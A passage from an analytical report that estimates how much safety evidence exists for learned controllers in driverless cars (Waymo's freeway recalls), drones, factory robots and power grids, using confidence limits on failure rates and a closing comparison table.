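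The order applied to California freeways and did not affect city service. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

One of the November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes and applies to 4,488 cars. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent fix. The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Reuters, in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for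 this problem before it filed the recall.

None of the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes caused a collision or an injury, so they would add nothing to the injury figures in the first table even if those figures covered freeways. Injury figures give this dangerous behaviour no weight until someone is hurt, which is a different problem from the usual worry that an average gives a rare disaster too little weight. The 11 entries are also weak evidence that entering a closed lane is harmless, because even if they were independent, they would be consistent with a collision probability of up to 24% per entry.

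The entries were probably not independent. The 13 spring entries happened on three days, with seven on May 18, and all three November cars entered the same closure. Cars of the same generation run much the same software, so if one car enters a closure by mistake, the next one to arrive is likely to do the same.

Calculating a failure rate from these 24 entries requires knowing how many closures the cars encountered in total. Waymo describes its freeway mileage only as limited. The cars would have entered one in 1,000 closures if they had encountered 24,000, but one in ten if they had encountered 240.

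The failures also continued after each update, and the same seems to have happened with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now investigating whether the recall update failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations came after it. This supports Littlewood's advice to treat a program as new after every fix.

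### Did learned components cause the failures?

The public documents don't show whether learned components caused the freeway failures. On its summer recall form, Waymo named the entire driving system as the faulty component and left the description of the cause blank.

According to the form, the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. A neural network usually recognizes cones and signs in camera images. The wrong priority could equally have come from a learned policy or a hand-written rule. Missing information may also have contributed, because the remedy included better ways to identify planned closures in advance and more help from remote staff.

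Two other recalls suggest that a car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. In the school-bus case, the cars stopped, or began to stop, but then moved off too early. Waymo's filing mentions a feature designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, so two reasonable design goals may have conflicted.

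The right remedy depends on the cause. If a network fails to detect the cones, a safety filter that relies on the same network will miss them too. If the car detects the cones but gives them too little weight, a simple rule against entering a coned-off lane could prevent most of these failures.

### Is the overall record what counts?

Waymo answers its critics by pointing to its overall record. In a statement quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the company calls recalls a standard part of refining its technology and argues that its cars are making roads safer. It told Potter that the freeway events were "largely isolated incidents".

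Waymo argues more generally on its safety page that its cars' crash rate could not be so much lower than human drivers' if the cars couldn't handle the difficult situations that people handle. The cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. Waymo also cites a RAND study, which found that introducing cars early, when they are only slightly better than human drivers, would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

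This is a strong argument about common hazards. Avoiding 841 injury crashes is a large benefit, and 24 lane entries with no reported injuries don't outweigh it. Anyone deciding whether driverless taxis should replace human drivers in Phoenix should base the decision mostly on the overall record.

The argument is much weaker for hazards that are uncommon in the record. Suppose 1% of the miles had been on freeways, and the injury rate there had been ten times the human benchmark of 3.77. The combined rate would be

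$$0.99 \times 0.67 + 0.01 \times 37.7 \approx 1.04$$

per million miles. That is still 72% below the benchmark, so a company could report an impressive average while its cars were extremely dangerous on freeways. Waymo's actual comparison leaves freeways out, which avoids this kind of dilution but also means that the 82% provides no direct evidence about freeway driving.

California's decision fits the evidence fairly well, because it kept the service running where the record is strong and stopped it where the cars had repeatedly failed. But the ban may also cause injuries, because some passengers will now make their freeway trips with human drivers, who crash too. Without a comparison for freeways, we can't tell whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes. The failures came in groups and returned after two updates, so "isolated" describes them poorly.

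### Drones: what ten flights can show

There is much less evidence from real flights of learned drone policies. Mestres and colleagues flew a real drone but did not report the number of flights, and Yun and colleagues tested their filter only in simulation.

A laboratory can easily fly a drone ten times in each test condition and count the successes. The table shows how little that proves.

| Successful flights out of ten | Observed failure rate | 95% upper limit |
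|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 26% |
| 9 | 10% | 39% |
| 8 | 20% | 51% |
| 7 | 30% | 61% |

Ten flights each are also too few to compare two controllers reliably. Suppose one succeeds in all ten flights and the other in seven. If the two were equally reliable and three of the twenty flights ended in crashes, all three crashes would fall on the second controller about 10.5% of the time.

Combining test results from different conditions gives a tighter limit on the average failure probability, but not on the probability in each condition. If a drone completes ten flights in each of five kinds of wind without a failure, those 50 flights limit its failure probability to 5.8% for an equal mix of those winds. For the strongest wind alone, the limit is still 26% because only ten of the flights tested it.

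Laboratory flights are often short, which further widens the gap between what they can show and an hourly requirement. Ten one-minute flights without a crash only put an upper bound of about 18 per hour on the failure rate. EASA's planned limit for catastrophic failures of passenger air taxis over cities is one per billion flight hours. A palm-sized drone in a netted arena doesn't have to meet that limit, but its flights are no evidence that the same policy could come close to it in a larger aircraft.

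Developers could run many more than ten test flights at modest cost. A team that flew 100 five-minute missions a day would complete 3,000 in a month. If none failed, the failure probability would be at most about one in 1,000 per mission, or 1.2 failures per 100 flight hours. That might be low enough to justify flying over an empty field, but not over a crowd.

### Robots: success rates and unsafe events

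Tests of learned robot policies usually report how often the robot finished its task. Even a high success rate can mean frequent failures in continuous work. The version of GR00T N1.6 that Kim tested had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in its original simulator. At that rate, an arm making one attempt a minute would fail about 11 times in an eight-hour shift. The same policy completed no tasks in Kim's own simulator.

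Most failed attempts hurt nobody, and a successful attempt can still be dangerous. For example, a robot arm may knock a tool off the table before putting a part in the right box. Similarly, one of GS and colleagues' four-legged robots nearly always finished its task but exceeded its safety budget. Laboratories therefore need to record unsafe events separately from unfinished tasks.

Measuring how often a robot causes an unsafe event takes many more trials than measuring its success rate. Fifty trials are enough to show that a robot succeeds most of the time. But if none of the 50 includes an unsafe event, the probability of one could still be 5.8% per attempt, which would mean 28 unsafe events per shift.

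The earlier tests of a real humanoid and of RACER's small car don't give a failure rate for the finished policies.

The gap Agia describes between controlled tests and reliability in use exists partly because a person usually resets the setup between laboratory trials. They put the objects back, check that the camera points the right way and restart the program. In a factory or a home, the robot has to carry on from wherever the last attempt ended, so a dropped object or a dirty lens can affect everything that follows.

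A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose something knocks the camera out of place once per 1,000 attempts on average, and nobody notices for another 200 attempts. A laboratory that runs 50 trials after carefully aligning the camera has a 95% chance of never seeing the problem. In continuous use, the robot would make

$$\frac{200}{1{,}000 + 200} \approx 17\%$$

of its attempts with the camera out of place. The event that starts the trouble is rare, but the robot spends a sixth of its working life in trouble.

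Short trials also miss slow changes, such as wear on the grippers and changes in the habits of people nearby. Someone who keeps their distance from a robot arm on the first day may reach past it without looking after a month without problems. A useful deployment record would therefore include hours of operation, how often a person intervened, and every unsafe contact, including those during successful attempts.

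For a robot that works beside people, a risk analysis like those described earlier sets the required safety level. If that level is SIL 2, the safety function can fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three million hours of testing without such a failure, equivalent to about 340 robots running day and night for a year. This is one reason to put the safety function in a separate component, such as a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close, instead of relying on the learned policy.

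### Power grids: surviving the loss of any one element

Grid operators work to a requirement that has no probability in it. The grid must keep running within its limits after losing any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, because a grid with $N$ elements has to work with any $N-1$ of them. For overloads, the rule requires that for every element $k$,

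$$\max_\ell \rho_\ell^{(-k)} \le 1,$$

where $\rho_\ell^{(-k)}$ is the load on line $\ell$ after the loss of element $k$, as a share of that line's limit.

If two identical lines supply a town, each can carry at most half its limit, because either may have to take over the whole load. With four lines, each can carry up to 75%. If all four were at 89%, nothing would be overloaded, but the loss of one would push the other three to 119%. (On a real network the load doesn't divide so evenly, so operators have to simulate each loss.)

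A learned controller can look safe while breaking the rule that the grid must survive a line failure. Researchers commonly score these controllers by how long the simulated grid survives and how heavily its lines are loaded. Malik's safety shield, for example, checked the loads one step after each action, but not whether the grid would survive if a line then failed.

The average survival time is also hard to interpret. Malik's shielded policy lasted 188 steps out of 200 on average in normal operation. That average would result if 94% of episodes ran to the end and the other 6% collapsed immediately, or if every episode ended in a blackout at step 188. An operator would want to know the share of episodes with a blackout, and how much of the grid each one cut off.

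Malik's best controller faced only 20 forced outages, and even a random sample of that size is a weak test of a rule that must hold for every element. If 5% of the lines were each capable of causing a blackout when lost, 20 random outages would miss all of them 36% of the time.

Grids are easier to check than cars in one respect, because engineers can list the single failures in advance, while nobody can list everything that might appear in front of a car. A grid with 1,000 elements needs 1,000 simulations to check the loss of each element once. Demand and weather change, so repeating those checks for every hour of a year would take 8.76 million simulations, which is a lot of computing but possible.

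The rule doesn't cover simultaneous losses, and a grid with 1,000 elements has 499,500 possible pairs. After one outage, the grid is therefore at risk from a second until it is secure again. Suppose each element fails once in ten years on average, so that the grid loses one about 100 times a year. If it took ten hours to make the grid secure again after each loss, a second element would fail in that window about 11 times a year. If it took half an hour, this would happen about once every two years. These figures assume independent failures, and a storm that brings down several lines at once would make both rates higher.

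A learned controller could be valuable in that half hour because it can quickly evaluate many ways of reconnecting the lines. But the grid would be in an unusual state, for which the controller has probably had the least training. Malik tested the controllers only in simulation, so they have no record on a live grid. At first, an operator could use such a controller only to recommend actions, and simulate each one against the full list of single losses before carrying it out.

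### The four fields compared

The rows below use different units because the evidence does. All the limits are at 95% confidence.

| Field | Exposure | Observed failures | Supported upper limit | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, city streets | 271.3 million driverless miles | 3 crashes with a serious injury or death | 2.9 per 100 million miles | Below the human rate of about 21 |
| Cars, deaths | The same miles | Between 0 and 3, not reported separately | Between 1.1 and 2.9 per 100 million miles | Below the human rate, 1.09 nationally in 2013 |
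| Cars, freeways | Limited mileage, number of closures unknown | 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones | None | Reliable response to closures and emergency vehicles |
| Drones | Real flights without a published count | None reported | None; ten clean flights would give 26% per flight | One in a billion hours for each catastrophic failure of a passenger air taxi |
| Robots | 68 simulated factory tasks for each of seven learned models | No task completed | None for unsafe events | Set by risk analysis; at most one dangerous failure in a million hours at SIL 2 |
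| Power grids | 20 simulated outages | No blackouts with the best controller | 14% per outage | Survive the loss of any one element |
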